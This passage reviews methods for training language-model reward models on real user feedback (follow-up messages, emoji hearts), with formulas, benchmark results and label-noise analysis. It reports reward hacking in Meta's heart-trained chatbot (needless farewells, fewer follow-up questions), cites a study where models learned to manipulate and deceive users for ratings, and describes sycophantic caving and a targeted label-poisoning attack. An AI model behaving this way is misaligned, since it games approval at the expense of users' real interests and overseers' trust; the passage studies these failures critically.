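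These rates depend heavily on the definition of feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, classified WildChat messages with GPT-4o and also counted refinements and added details as feedback. By that definition, users asked the model to try again and said how in about 36% of follow-ups. Using 36% instead of 17% roughly doubles the estimated supply of labels and halves the estimated traffic a developer needs. Both teams found praise in only 1% to 2% of follow-ups.

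For the full dataset, Peng and colleagues replaced the three classes with five levels of satisfaction:

- rejection, such as "This is wrong."
- correction of an error, such as "I asked for Python, not C++."
- neutral or unclear
- positive engagement, in which the user builds on the response with evident interest
- clear satisfaction, such as "Perfect answer."

They told the classifier to choose neutral unless it had strong evidence for another label, and later discarded whatever was still neutral. The bread reply would count as a correction.

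Before discarding the neutral messages, they looked for any that could be counted as positive. They reasoned that if a user praised a response, the responses just before and after it on the same topic were probably good too. They converted each user message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for neutral messages that were within two turns of a positive one and had an embedding similarity to it above 0.6. This turned 12,310 neutral cases into positive ones. The evidence for their assumption is a check of 20 examples, 90% of which fitted it.

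Another correction dealt with justified refusals. When a model declines a dangerous request and the user protests, the protest would normally become a negative label. The team used gpt-oss-120b to find such cases and fixed about 572 of them, or about 0.3% of the 186,000 examples in the final dataset.

To measure the effect of the 572 labels, the team retrained the smaller of its two reward models without the fix and tested both versions on pairs from the benchmark RM-Bench. On dangerous prompts, the model without the fix correctly preferred the refusal in 28.5% of pairs, compared with 90.4% for the model with it. On harmless prompts, it preferred the helpful answer over the refusal in 97.0% of pairs, compared with 72.0%. Training on the uncorrected protests had biased the model against refusals of every kind. The fix overcorrected somewhat, so the model preferred refusals too often on harmless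 prompts. Refusals are rare in WildChat, so a few hundred labels may supply most of the reward model's training on them. The bias against refusals is systematic, so feedback from more users would not remove it.

### A loss for ordered labels

The four remaining levels have an order but no fixed distances. A correction is better than a rejection, though nobody can say by how much. Peng and colleagues therefore used ordinal regression, which predicts the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the label lies above each boundary. They numbered the levels from 1 for rejection to 4 for clear satisfaction. For a response x with label y, the loss is

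loss = −Σ [ 1(y > k) · log P(y > k | x) + (1 − 1(y > k)) · log(1 − P(y > k | x)) ], summed over k = 1, 2, 3

where 1(y > k) is one if the label is above k and zero otherwise. The reward is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

which is the label the model expects on average. Suppose the reward model gives the bread recipe a 90% chance of doing better than a rejection, a 60% chance of doing better than a correction and a 10% chance of clear satisfaction. Its score is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. The user's reply makes the true label 2, so the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.4 − log 0.9, or about 1.13. Most of that comes from the second boundary, where the model put 60% on the wrong side. If the user had rejected the recipe outright, the loss would have been 3.32.

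These scores have a fixed zero point, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, so a developer can compare responses to different prompts or set one minimum score for all prompts. But as with thumbs ratings, the reward model may partly learn which topics draw complaints.

### Where WildReward wins and loses

Peng and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with eight reward models that other developers had trained on preference pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

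| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward leads on two of seven tests and beats only one of the eight competitors on RewardBench. Its clearest win is on the hard part of RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model still prefers the right answer when length and style favour the wrong one. Peng and colleagues think this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. The base model could also explain the win, since WildReward starts from Qwen3, released in 2025, while most of the competitors are built on older Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. Peng and colleagues did not train Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs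 for comparison.

The team also used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online DPO. In this method, the model being trained generates several new responses to each prompt, and the reward model picks the best and worst as a preference pair. This raised the trained model's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, an established reward model, picked the pairs. With responses generated before training, the average reached only 58.6.

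Peng and colleagues tested the value of having many users by building pairs of datasets that were equal in size but differed tenfold in the number of contributors. The reward models trained on more users did better at each dataset size tested. Jin and colleagues likewise found that a policy trained on conversations from 1,268 users did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from 10 heavy users. Spreading the same amount of data across more people therefore makes it more useful, which gives user feedback an advantage over data from a small group of hired annotators.

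### How much of the signal comes from the user

WildReward needs no hired annotators, but it relies on a language model to interpret what each user meant and to decide which refusals were justified. If a user's message is unclear, the instructions for the five-level classifier allow it to assess the response directly, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection. These labels reflect the classifier's assessment of the response and contain no feedback from the user.

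Peng and colleagues do not report how often this happened, but the totals suggest it may have been common. The 12,310 recovered cases enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies about 55,000 positive labels, or three in ten. The original sample had one positive follow-up for every 17 negative ones. Counting engagement as praise explains some of the difference, and the classifier's own classifications could explain much of the rest.

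A direct test would have gpt-oss-120b grade the same responses without seeing any follow-up, then train an identical reward model on those grades. The difference between the two reward models would show what the users had added. Without that comparison, the benchmark results show that the whole pipeline works but not how much the users contribute to it. AI judges can also produce labels without user feedback, and a developer who relies on one to clean that feedback is already paying part of what such labeling would cost.

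### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Liu and colleagues describe follow-ups as a noisy signal, but Peng and colleagues used them to build a competitive reward model. Both used WildChat, so the data source cannot explain the difference.

The two studies used the feedback differently. Liu and colleagues used complaints to choose which requests GPT-4o-mini should answer again, then trained their model to imitate the new answers. The model could learn almost as much from GPT-4o-mini's answers to any other requests, so the complaints added little. WildReward trains a reward model to predict the user's verdict itself. A reward model also averages over many users, so one mistaken label does less harm than one bad answer that a policy learns to imitate.

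The pipelines also filter feedback differently. WildReward drops unclear messages and corrects for protests against refusals, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on everything the detector found. Jin and colleagues tested the effect of filtering. They had a model rewrite responses that users had complained about, then discarded any rewrite that a separate reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality cases. Training raised the win rate on their user-based test by 23.4 points with these filters and by 2.5 points without them.

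The base models were two years apart, and the tests measured different things. WildReward's main benchmarks measure whether a reward model can choose between two finished responses, while WildBench measures whether a policy can write a good one. The results are compatible if follow-ups contain enough information to rank responses but complaints are a poor guide to which requests a model most needs to practise. Only Liu and colleagues included random conversations as a control, though, so their test of whether the feedback itself adds anything is stricter.

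### Learning from the words as well as the verdict

Labelling the bread recipe "bad" discards the most useful words in the user's reply. Jin and colleagues keep them by using the reply to build a preference pair. A model reads the original response and the complaint and writes a revised version, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the revision. They also have a model summarise each user's earlier conversations as a short persona, which they include in the prompt so that the policy can learn that this user wants metric units without assuming that everyone does.

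Their results show more benefit from the content of feedback than those of Liu and colleagues. An AI judge estimated whether the user would rate each model's answer above the original ChatGPT response. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites that ignored the user's complaint, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used it. Using the complaint thus added 5.7 points to the 13.8 gained without it. On two standard benchmarks, which have no user history, the difference was about one point or less. The content of feedback seems to help most when the test measures what those same users would like.

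To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the team replaced ChatGPT's side of each conversation with responses from Llama but left the users' complaints unchanged, so a user might object to a mistake that no longer appears. The filters presumably remove some of these mismatches. The team also reports a gain on reasoning benchmarks, from 26.5% to 31.8%, but in that experiment simulated users pointed out errors that human annotators had already located.

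Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels, rewrites and a reward model. They start from the observation that a model often knows how to improve its response once it has seen the user's reply. So they show the model the original prompt together with the reply and ask how probable each token of its old response now looks. The training signal for a token is

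A = log [ P(token | prompt, reply) / P(token | prompt) ]

with the earlier tokens of the response given in both cases. Suppose the model gave "cups" a probability of 0.5 when it wrote the recipe, and gives it 0.05 after reading that the user wants metric units. The signal is log 0.1, or −2.3, and training makes "cups" less likely. The word "flour" is about as probable as before, so its signal is near zero. A thumbs-down on the whole recipe would have penalised both words. Researchers call this self-distillation, because the model with the extra information serves as teacher to the same model without it.

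Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which contained about 50,000 follow-ups. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The two Olmo models improved slightly. These gains are modest, and the dataset was small. Its responses came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models were learning from reactions to text they had not written. The method also depends on the user's judgment. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong and the model gives in, the signal trains it to give in sooner.

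*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both a score for each action and the content of any correction. OpenClaw is a software agent that carries out tasks on a person's computer. After each action, a judge model reads what happened next, such as a user's reply or an error message. The judge rates the action several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0), and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, the judge also condenses it into a short hint, such as "use metric units". The policy with the hint then serves as the teacher for the same policy without it, much as in the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Every judged action gets a score but only some yield a hint, so the training loss adds a term for the scores to a term for the hints.

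Hints can make training unstable. A vague or mistaken hint may lead the teacher to give high probability to tokens that the policy would almost never produce, which causes very large updates. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several hints, choose the one that makes the teacher's most likely next tokens overlap most with the policy's, and cap the size of each token's update.

They tested the system on a simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher, each with a hidden preference. The student disliked bold text and numbered lists, for example, and the teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens. They counted how many sessions passed before the agent's first response satisfied the preference three times in a row.

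| Method | One model trained for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes and leaves the model unchanged | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Scores alone helped more than hints alone, probably because they were available after every action, and combining the two was fastest. But with a separate model for each user, training was no faster than storing notes. A developer who only wants an assistant to remember to use metric units may not need to change its weights. The simulated users were also unusually easy to learn from. They were played by another language model, complained every time a response broke a simple rule, and never changed their minds or left without commenting.

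Two later papers refine the use of the next message. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) has the model keep a list of guesses about a user's preferences. Teacher and student both receive the list, but only the teacher receives the next message. Sharing the list keeps the teacher's answers close to what the student could have inferred without that message. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) treats a simulated user's reaction as noisy evidence about one stretch of a task and adds it to an automatic check of whether the agent completed the whole task. This method raised the average score across nine task domains for models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The gains were concentrated in telecom support, where the reactions were informative, and results in some other domains got worse.

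## Training a reward model on emoji reactions

Developers can interpret a heart reaction without a language model, because they know which message the user tapped and few people send a heart to complain. Emoji reactions therefore avoid the detection errors that come with follow-up messages, but users give them far less often. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on hearts and used it to train the language model behind its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold a response and pick a heart from a menu. They do this for about 0.1% of messages, one-sixth of the rate at which Google's developers rated their coding assistant.

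The team wanted a signal from users because annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share users' priorities. The method is to choose a signal, train a classifier to predict it, and add the classifier's score to the rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Choosing the signal

Han and colleagues say the signal should be common enough to fill a training set, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They admit that the choice of signal often begins with "vibes".

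To test the third criterion, they ran a logistic regression, which relates a set of inputs to the odds of an outcome. The outcome was retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after the first day. The inputs were users' rates of hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down on the first day, with controls such as the number of prompts sent and how often users generated images. A rate of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 1.08 times the odds of retention. For the same difference, the odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If 30% of users normally stay, an odds ratio of 1.08 corresponds to 31.6% staying.

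This correlation does not show that hearts, or the responses that receive them, cause people to return. Someone who already likes the chatbot may both send hearts and return, and the controls only partly account for that. The regression also compares users, whereas a reward model has to compare responses.

The effect would be tiny even if it were causal. Ten percentage points is 100 times the average rate of heart reactions, and the most successful model in the study raised that rate only from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the average user's rate rose by those 0.028 percentage points, the odds of retention would be about 1.0002 times as high, and a retention rate of 30% would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

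The regression is also weak evidence that hearts are better than thumbs. Han and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the odds ratios, and a ten-point difference may be more unusual for one signal than the other. They also favoured hearts because their own reading suggested that users gave them to encouraging, positive responses, so tone was part of the target from the start.

### A classifier for rare clicks

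The reward model, which the team calls P[Love], is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It reads up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the response, and puts out a number r. The predicted probability of a heart is again sigmoid(r), and training minimises the binary cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[ s · log P(heart) + (1 − s) · log(1 − P(heart)) ]

where s is 1 if the response received a heart and 0 if it did not.

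About one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so on a random sample of a million messages, a classifier could be 99.9% accurate by never predicting one. The team therefore raised the share of hearts in its million examples to 10%. Collecting those 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages.

This resampling inflates the predicted probabilities, but by a known amount. The odds of a heart are about 1 to 999 in live traffic and 1 to 9 in the training set, so they are 111 times as high. The logarithm of 111 is about 4.7. If the team sampled at random among the messages with hearts and among those without, every message's log-odds rise by the same amount:

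r in the training set = r in live traffic + 4.7

To estimate the real probability, a developer subtracts 4.7 from r before applying the sigmoid. A predicted 50% chance of a heart becomes about 0.9%, and a predicted 10% chance becomes about 0.1%. The subtraction lowers every score equally, so the ranking of responses stays the same, and a developer who only wants the best of several candidates can skip it.

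Resampling does not change what a missing heart means. A message without one is not a dislike. The user may not know about the menu, may never send emoji, or may have read a good answer and closed the app. Since only one message in a thousand gets a heart, almost all good responses carry the label 0. Leaving aside accidental or ironic hearts, the classifier estimates a product:

P(heart) = P(user likes the response) · P(user sends a heart, given that they like it)

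Ranking responses by hearts reliably ranks them by how many people liked them only if users who like a response are equally likely to send a heart whatever the response is. Suppose that 90% of users like a correct answer about a tax deadline and one in 2,000 of those sends a heart, while 60% like a warm goodnight message and one in 200 of those sends a heart. The heart rates are 0.045% and 0.3%, so the goodnight message gets nearly seven times as many hearts from an equal number of readers, although fewer of them liked it.

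Meta's data has this kind of imbalance. Hearts are concentrated in conversations where users bond with the assistant, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing, and users often send a heart to end a conversation warmly.

Training on hearts also penalizes refusals, because users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down, even when it was right to. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but saw little improvement and left them in. WildReward could correct a similar bias because users had written their objections, which are much easier to find than missing hearts.

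### Testing the classifier

On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85. In other words, 85% of the time it scored a randomly chosen response with a heart higher than a randomly chosen one without. As with thumbs ratings, part of this accuracy may come from the conversation rather than the response. A user who writes "thank you, good night" may send a heart whatever the chatbot answers.

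Han and colleagues used Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness comparisons to test whether a reward model can learn to rank responses to the same prompt from labels on individual responses. From each preference pair they kept one response at random, labelled 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 otherwise. A classifier trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at choosing between two responses than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. The gap shrank as the data grew and was marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

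The result is encouraging for the loss function, but the test was easier than learning from heart reactions. In the test, an annotator had judged every response, about half the labels were positive, and a label of 0 meant that someone had preferred another answer.

A developer can also use a classifier to make preference pairs. In *The Perfect Blend*, an earlier Meta project, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on people's interactions with a model to predict whether they would engage with a response. They then had a language model write four responses to each of 129,692 prompts, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt to train a second reward model. These pairs contain no new human judgments, so any mistaken preference in the classifier passes to the second model.

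The most practical test for Meta was whether P[Love] could predict how users would respond to a new model. The team computed each of ten earlier models' average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in the rate of heart reactions when Meta had A/B tested that model. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, which still indicates a strong relationship. Han and colleagues propose using the score to block releases predicted to earn fewer hearts, alongside checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that slow signals such as retention are much harder to predict this way.

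None of the ten models was trained directly on heart reactions. Their reward model scores differed as a side effect of other changes, and heart reactions varied with the scores. This correlation may not hold for a policy trained to raise the score, because that training can lead to reward hacking.

### Adding hearts to the rewards

The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already followed instructions. The team trained it on three rewards at once: P[Love], a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model. The last two had learned from annotators' preference pairs. Following the method in *The Perfect Blend*, each reward had its own set of prompts, and a weight set how strongly it influenced each update:

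update = 0.7 · g(helpfulness) + 0.3 · g(safety) + w · g(hearts)

Here g is the change to the policy's parameters that would raise one reward on the prompts used for that reward. The weight w was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a "moderate" model and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one.

The optimiser computes g by applying rejection sampling to four responses per prompt, excluding any that drift too far from the reference model. The team repeated this for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each. One run used 256 H100 GPUs for one to two days.

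Picking the best of four responses amplifies small preferences. Suppose one response in 100 contains a farewell and responses with farewells always score highest. For 3.9% of prompts (1 − 0.99⁴), at least one of the four responses will contain a farewell, so the selected response will too. That is almost four times the policy's original rate, and the next round starts from there.

The limit on drift and the other two rewards counteract this, but the helpfulness model scores only responses to its own prompts. Han and colleagues don't describe a helpfulness check on responses to the heart reward's prompts, so nothing would directly penalize a needless goodbye there.

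### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta then assigned users at random to the three models, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
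| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on heart reactions led users to give more of them. The average P[Love] score rose by 18% for the moderate model and 33% for the aggressive one. The score ranked the models correctly but predicted somewhat larger gains than those measured with live users. The 95% confidence interval for the live gain is 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate model and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many. The aggressive model's gain is large enough that this doesn't matter much, but the moderate model's gain could be due to chance.

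Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages are a poor measure because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter, and these are 0.07 and 0.25. If the loss were the same on every prompt and the scores were on their original scale, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate model's about 52% of the time and to the aggressive model's about 56%. That is a modest loss on average, though it could be much larger on some prompts. Unsafe responses also became slightly more common. Han and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

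The most obvious change was that responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Their average length stayed within 2% of the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Many of the hearts in the training data had come from much the same kinds of conversation.

The models also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often sent one as they left. The policy could write such farewells even though it could not make users want to leave. Both heart-trained models ended their responses with about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user sent the aggressive model a series of unintelligible messages, it replied to several in a row with a farewell.

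Examples from Han and colleagues suggest that reward hacking had already begun in the moderate model, although they say they saw it only in the aggressive one. In a comparison of the moderate model with the baseline, a user greets the chatbot, and the response with the higher heart score says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. The moderate model also accounts for about 60% of the total rise in "bye" messages but only about a third of the gain in hearts.

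The word "bye" by itself accounts for little of the 28% gain in hearts. It appeared in an extra 2.1% of messages, and if those messages received hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Much of the rest may come from the warmer tone.

Some of the increase could also come from how Meta calculated the rate, which is hearts divided by prompts. If people send at most one heart per conversation, at the end, then a model that ends conversations sooner will raise the rate without pleasing anyone more. Cutting a typical conversation from ten prompts to eight would raise it by 25%. Han and colleagues report neither conversation length nor hearts per user, so their results cannot rule this out. Chai Research had the opposite problem, since its continuation label rewarded responses that kept people talking.

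### Hearts and usefulness

The evidence shows that P[Love] predicts which models will earn more hearts, and that training on it produces a model that earns more. Han and colleagues conclude more broadly that their results show "a viable path for aligning LLMs directly to the users they serve". However, the evidence that hearts reflect usefulness comes mainly from the retention regression. The A/B test could have measured directly whether users of the heart-trained models were more likely to return, but the paper reports only how often they gave hearts.

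There is even less reason to expect more accurate answers. When the team examined P[Love], it seemed poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, and they decided it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues write that reward models in general often fail to separate true claims from false ones, and they added a separate language model to compare responses with verified facts, a check that would still be needed with a heart reward.

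The falling helpfulness score may partly reflect a difference between what users and annotators want, since it comes from a model of annotators' preferences, which Han and colleagues set out to look beyond. Someone who came for company may prefer a warmer response, and many users may be glad of fewer closing questions. But the heart score also favoured answering a greeting with a farewell, and it is hard to think of anyone who wants that.

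Outcomes that do not depend on either reward model would be better evidence. Meta could compare how many users of each model return, how often they have to repeat a question, and how many factual errors independent reviewers find in a sample of answers. If the aggressive model did as well as the baseline on all of these, its lower helpfulness score would matter less.

Approval can rise even when a model is working against the user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users and found that they reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get positive ratings. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how often this would happen in a real product. Meta's farewells are a much milder case, and the team could spot them easily by counting a single word. A model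 that earned hearts by agreeing with people would be harder to detect. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later Meta team (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tried hearts among several other signals and judged models of user signals unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

### Helpfulness as a constraint

Han and colleagues limited the farewells by trying several weights and preferring the moderate one. For future work, they propose giving the heart reward only to responses with a high helpfulness score. The optimiser could then no longer make up for a loss of helpfulness with more hearts.

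The method in *The Perfect Blend* can already include such a condition. After the policy writes four responses, the optimiser removes any that fail a check and picks the highest-scoring of the rest. If none pass, it can use a stored response that passes or skip the prompt.

Since helpfulness scores have no fixed zero, a developer could compare each response with a baseline answer to the same prompt, and keep it only if

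sigmoid(h(response) − h(baseline)) ≥ 0.5

where h is the helpfulness score. This requires the response to be at least as helpful as the baseline, according to the helpfulness model. Suppose a user types "hi", and the policy writes two farewells with heart scores of 0.06 and 0.05 and two offers of help with scores of 0.03 and 0.02. Without the condition, the optimiser selects the first farewell. With it, both farewells should fail, and the optimiser selects the better offer of help. If the user had typed "thanks, good night", a farewell would probably pass and could still win.

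Xu, Helenowski and colleagues offer some evidence that this kind of filtering works. When they trained without checks, performance on two coding benchmarks fell sharply after about 180 steps. With the checks, which for code were unit tests, performance kept improving, and one version of their method solved 76% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

A helpfulness score is much easier to game than a unit test, however. The helpfulness model is an imperfect reward model, and the policy might find friendly endings that the model wrongly accepts. The model may also accept a confident factual error, which neither score would penalise. Han and colleagues did not test the constraint, so it is unknown how much of the gain in hearts would remain under it.

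## How much traffic the method needs

At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand messages, the 100,000 hearts used to train its reward model correspond to about 100 million messages. A product that handles 10 million messages a day would reach that total in 10 days, while one that handles 10,000 a day would need about 27 years. But hearts are unusually rare, and a product with too little traffic to train on them may still collect many complaints.

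### From messages to usable labels

A developer can estimate the supply of labels with one multiplication:

usable labels per day = N · p · f · s

N is the number of messages a day, p is the share that the developer may use for training, f is the share that attract feedback, and s is the share of that feedback that survives filtering. The calculation for hearts set p and s to 1, which is optimistic. Suppose a coding assistant answers a million messages a day and the developer may train on 60% of them. Users rate 0.6% of the answers, as Google's developers did, and 70% of the ratings survive filtering. That leaves 1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.006 × 0.7 = 2,520 labels a day, so collecting 100,000 labels takes about 40 days. With p and s at 1, it would take about 17 days.

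Several of the projects described so far had datasets whose sizes were within a factor of about three of 100,000, though there is nothing special about that number. Meta's BlenderBot team had 94,428 user ratings, InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,207 prompts, and Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on 186,000 examples.

The method needs far less traffic if the complaints come from follow-up messages. Peng and colleagues classified 17% of the follow-ups in their WildChat sample as negative, and at that rate 100,000 complaints take about 590,000 follow-ups. The total number of user messages is higher, because the first message in a conversation isn't a follow-up. If the average conversation has four user messages, three of them are follow-ups, and the total comes to about 780,000 messages. The product with 10,000 messages a day would have them in 11 weeks instead of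 27 years.

A reward model needs examples of praise as well as complaints. Only 1% of the follow-ups in the same sample were positive, so collecting 100,000 examples of explicit praise would take 10 million follow-ups. A developer who wants equal numbers of good and bad examples has to plan traffic around the rarer label or find a substitute for it, as Peng and colleagues did when they counted engaged follow-up questions as approval. With hearts, negative examples are the ones in short supply, since a missing heart is not a complaint.

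### Which conversations a developer may use

p depends on the terms that users have accepted. Under their late-2025 terms, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turned a setting off, but by default they did not train on conversations from paid business plans or paid APIs. Companies revise these terms often, so a developer should estimate p using the terms that applied when the user sent the message.

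For a product with mainly business customers, p can be close to zero however much traffic the product has. If a company handles 50 million messages a day and 95% come from business accounts whose data it may not use, it can train on at most 2.5 million of them. The default setting also matters. If 90% of users leave training on by default but only 30% would turn it on themselves, asking for consent first triples the traffic needed to collect the same number of labels.

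Permission also affects which requests appear in the reward model's training data. Business conversations probably contain more contracts, spreadsheets and internal code than personal ones. If a reward model is trained only on feedback from personal accounts, its data will include few ratings of such work, even if the company later uses it to train the model that serves its business customers.

Multiplying the four factors assumes they are independent, which they may not be. If privacy-conscious users also complain more, the permitted conversations will yield fewer complaints than the overall rate suggests. If clicking a thumbs button gives permission under the terms to use that conversation, p is close to 1 for rated messages even when many users have opted out. A developer can avoid the problem by measuring the feedback rate only on permitted conversations.

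### The cost of wrong labels

A label count says little until one knows how many of the labels are wrong. Suppose each label has the same chance e of being wrong, independently of the others. If a candidate reward model is wrong on a share R of cases, it will disagree with the labels on a share

e + (1 − 2e) · R

because it disagrees either when it is wrong and the label is right or when it is right and the label is wrong. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves this result, which goes back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. The better of two candidates still disagrees with the labels less often on average, but the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 30% of labels wrong, candidates with true error rates of 10% and 20% disagree with the labels 34% and 38% of the time. A gap of ten points has become a gap of four.

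The random error in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of labels. Detecting a gap 2.5 times smaller therefore takes 2.5², or 6.25, times as many labels. In general, the data needed grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2e)²

The factor is about 2.2 when 16% of labels are wrong, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. One of InstructGPT's annotators would have disagreed with the majority roughly 16% of the time, by the estimate in the first section. Close to 40% of the complaints that GPT-4o-mini flagged in whole conversations were false alarms.

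Diochnos gives a full bound on the number of labels:

m ≥ 2 / (ε² · (1 − 2e)²) · ln(2H / δ)

With this many labels, a developer who picks the best-fitting of H candidates has at least a 1 − δ chance of getting one with a true error rate below ε. For 1,000 candidates, a 5% error rate and 95% confidence, the bound is about 8,500 labels when almost none are wrong and 53,000 when 30% are. These totals mean little for a real reward model, since the proof assumes that the number of candidates is finite and that one of them is exactly right. The ratio between them is more useful, because the same factor appears in other settings. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the error of a policy trained on n preference pairs, some with randomly flipped labels, is at most proportional to √(1/n) / (1 − 2e). To keep that bound constant as e rises, n must grow in proportion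 to 1 / (1 − 2e)².

Collecting several labels per example does not reduce the total number of labels needed. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares training directly on noisy labels with first taking a majority vote on every example. The basic voting scheme needs about the same total, or slightly more, because the number of voters per example also grows with 1 / (1 − 2e)². Most responses also have only one reader, so users could seldom vote on the same response.

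Including noise in the yield formula makes it possible to compare different signals:

clean-equivalent labels per day = N · p · f · s · (1 − 2e)²

Suppose that 5% of hearts and 40% of detected complaints are misleading. A thousand messages produce one heart, worth 0.81 of a clean label. A thousand follow-ups produce 170 complaints, worth 6.8 clean labels. The complaints are worth about eight times as much, and they would remain worth more until about 47% of them were misleading. The formula also shows when a filter is worth using. A filter that discards half the labels but cuts the error rate from 30% to 20% raises the clean-equivalent total by about an eighth. If it cut the rate only to 25%, the total would fall, and the developer would do better to keep all the labels.

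Developers can also correct the training loss for noise. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues replace the DPO loss for each pair with

[(1 − e) · loss(pair as labelled) − e · loss(pair reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

With e at 20%, this is 1.33 times the ordinary loss minus 0.33 times the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss on the true labels, so noise no longer shrinks the score gaps. It does not restore the lost information, and dividing by 1 − 2e makes individual updates more erratic. In experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method performed better under heavy noise than ordinary DPO. It requires an estimate of e, which the team obtained by trying several values and checking each on data held back from training.

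All of this assumes that errors are random, and users' errors often are not. Crowdworkers judged that a thumbs-down in BlenderBot's data was wrong far more often than a thumbs-up. Error rates also vary by topic. Wherever more than half of the labels are wrong, more data trains the reward model to prefer the opposite of what the developer wants.

Deliberate interference is worse still, and Diochnos presents a proof by Kearns and Li that shows why. Suppose 5% of honest feedback is on questions about one medicine, and an organised group supplies 4.8% of all feedback, all of it false labels on those questions. Honest labels on the medicine also make up about 4.8% of the total (5% of the remaining 95.2%). True and false labels are then equally common, so no learning method can tell them apart, however much feedback it has. The attack works because the group chooses which questions to mislabel.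 Another result in the same chapter shows that if an attacker can only flip labels at randomly chosen moments, learning needs no more data than it does with random noise.

### Enough traffic to test the result

After training, the developer needs more traffic to find out whether the new model is better. In an A/B test, users see either the old model, which earns positive feedback at a rate q₁, or the new one, which earns it at a rate q₂. With n prompts in each arm, the measured difference has a standard error of

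SE = √( [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / n )

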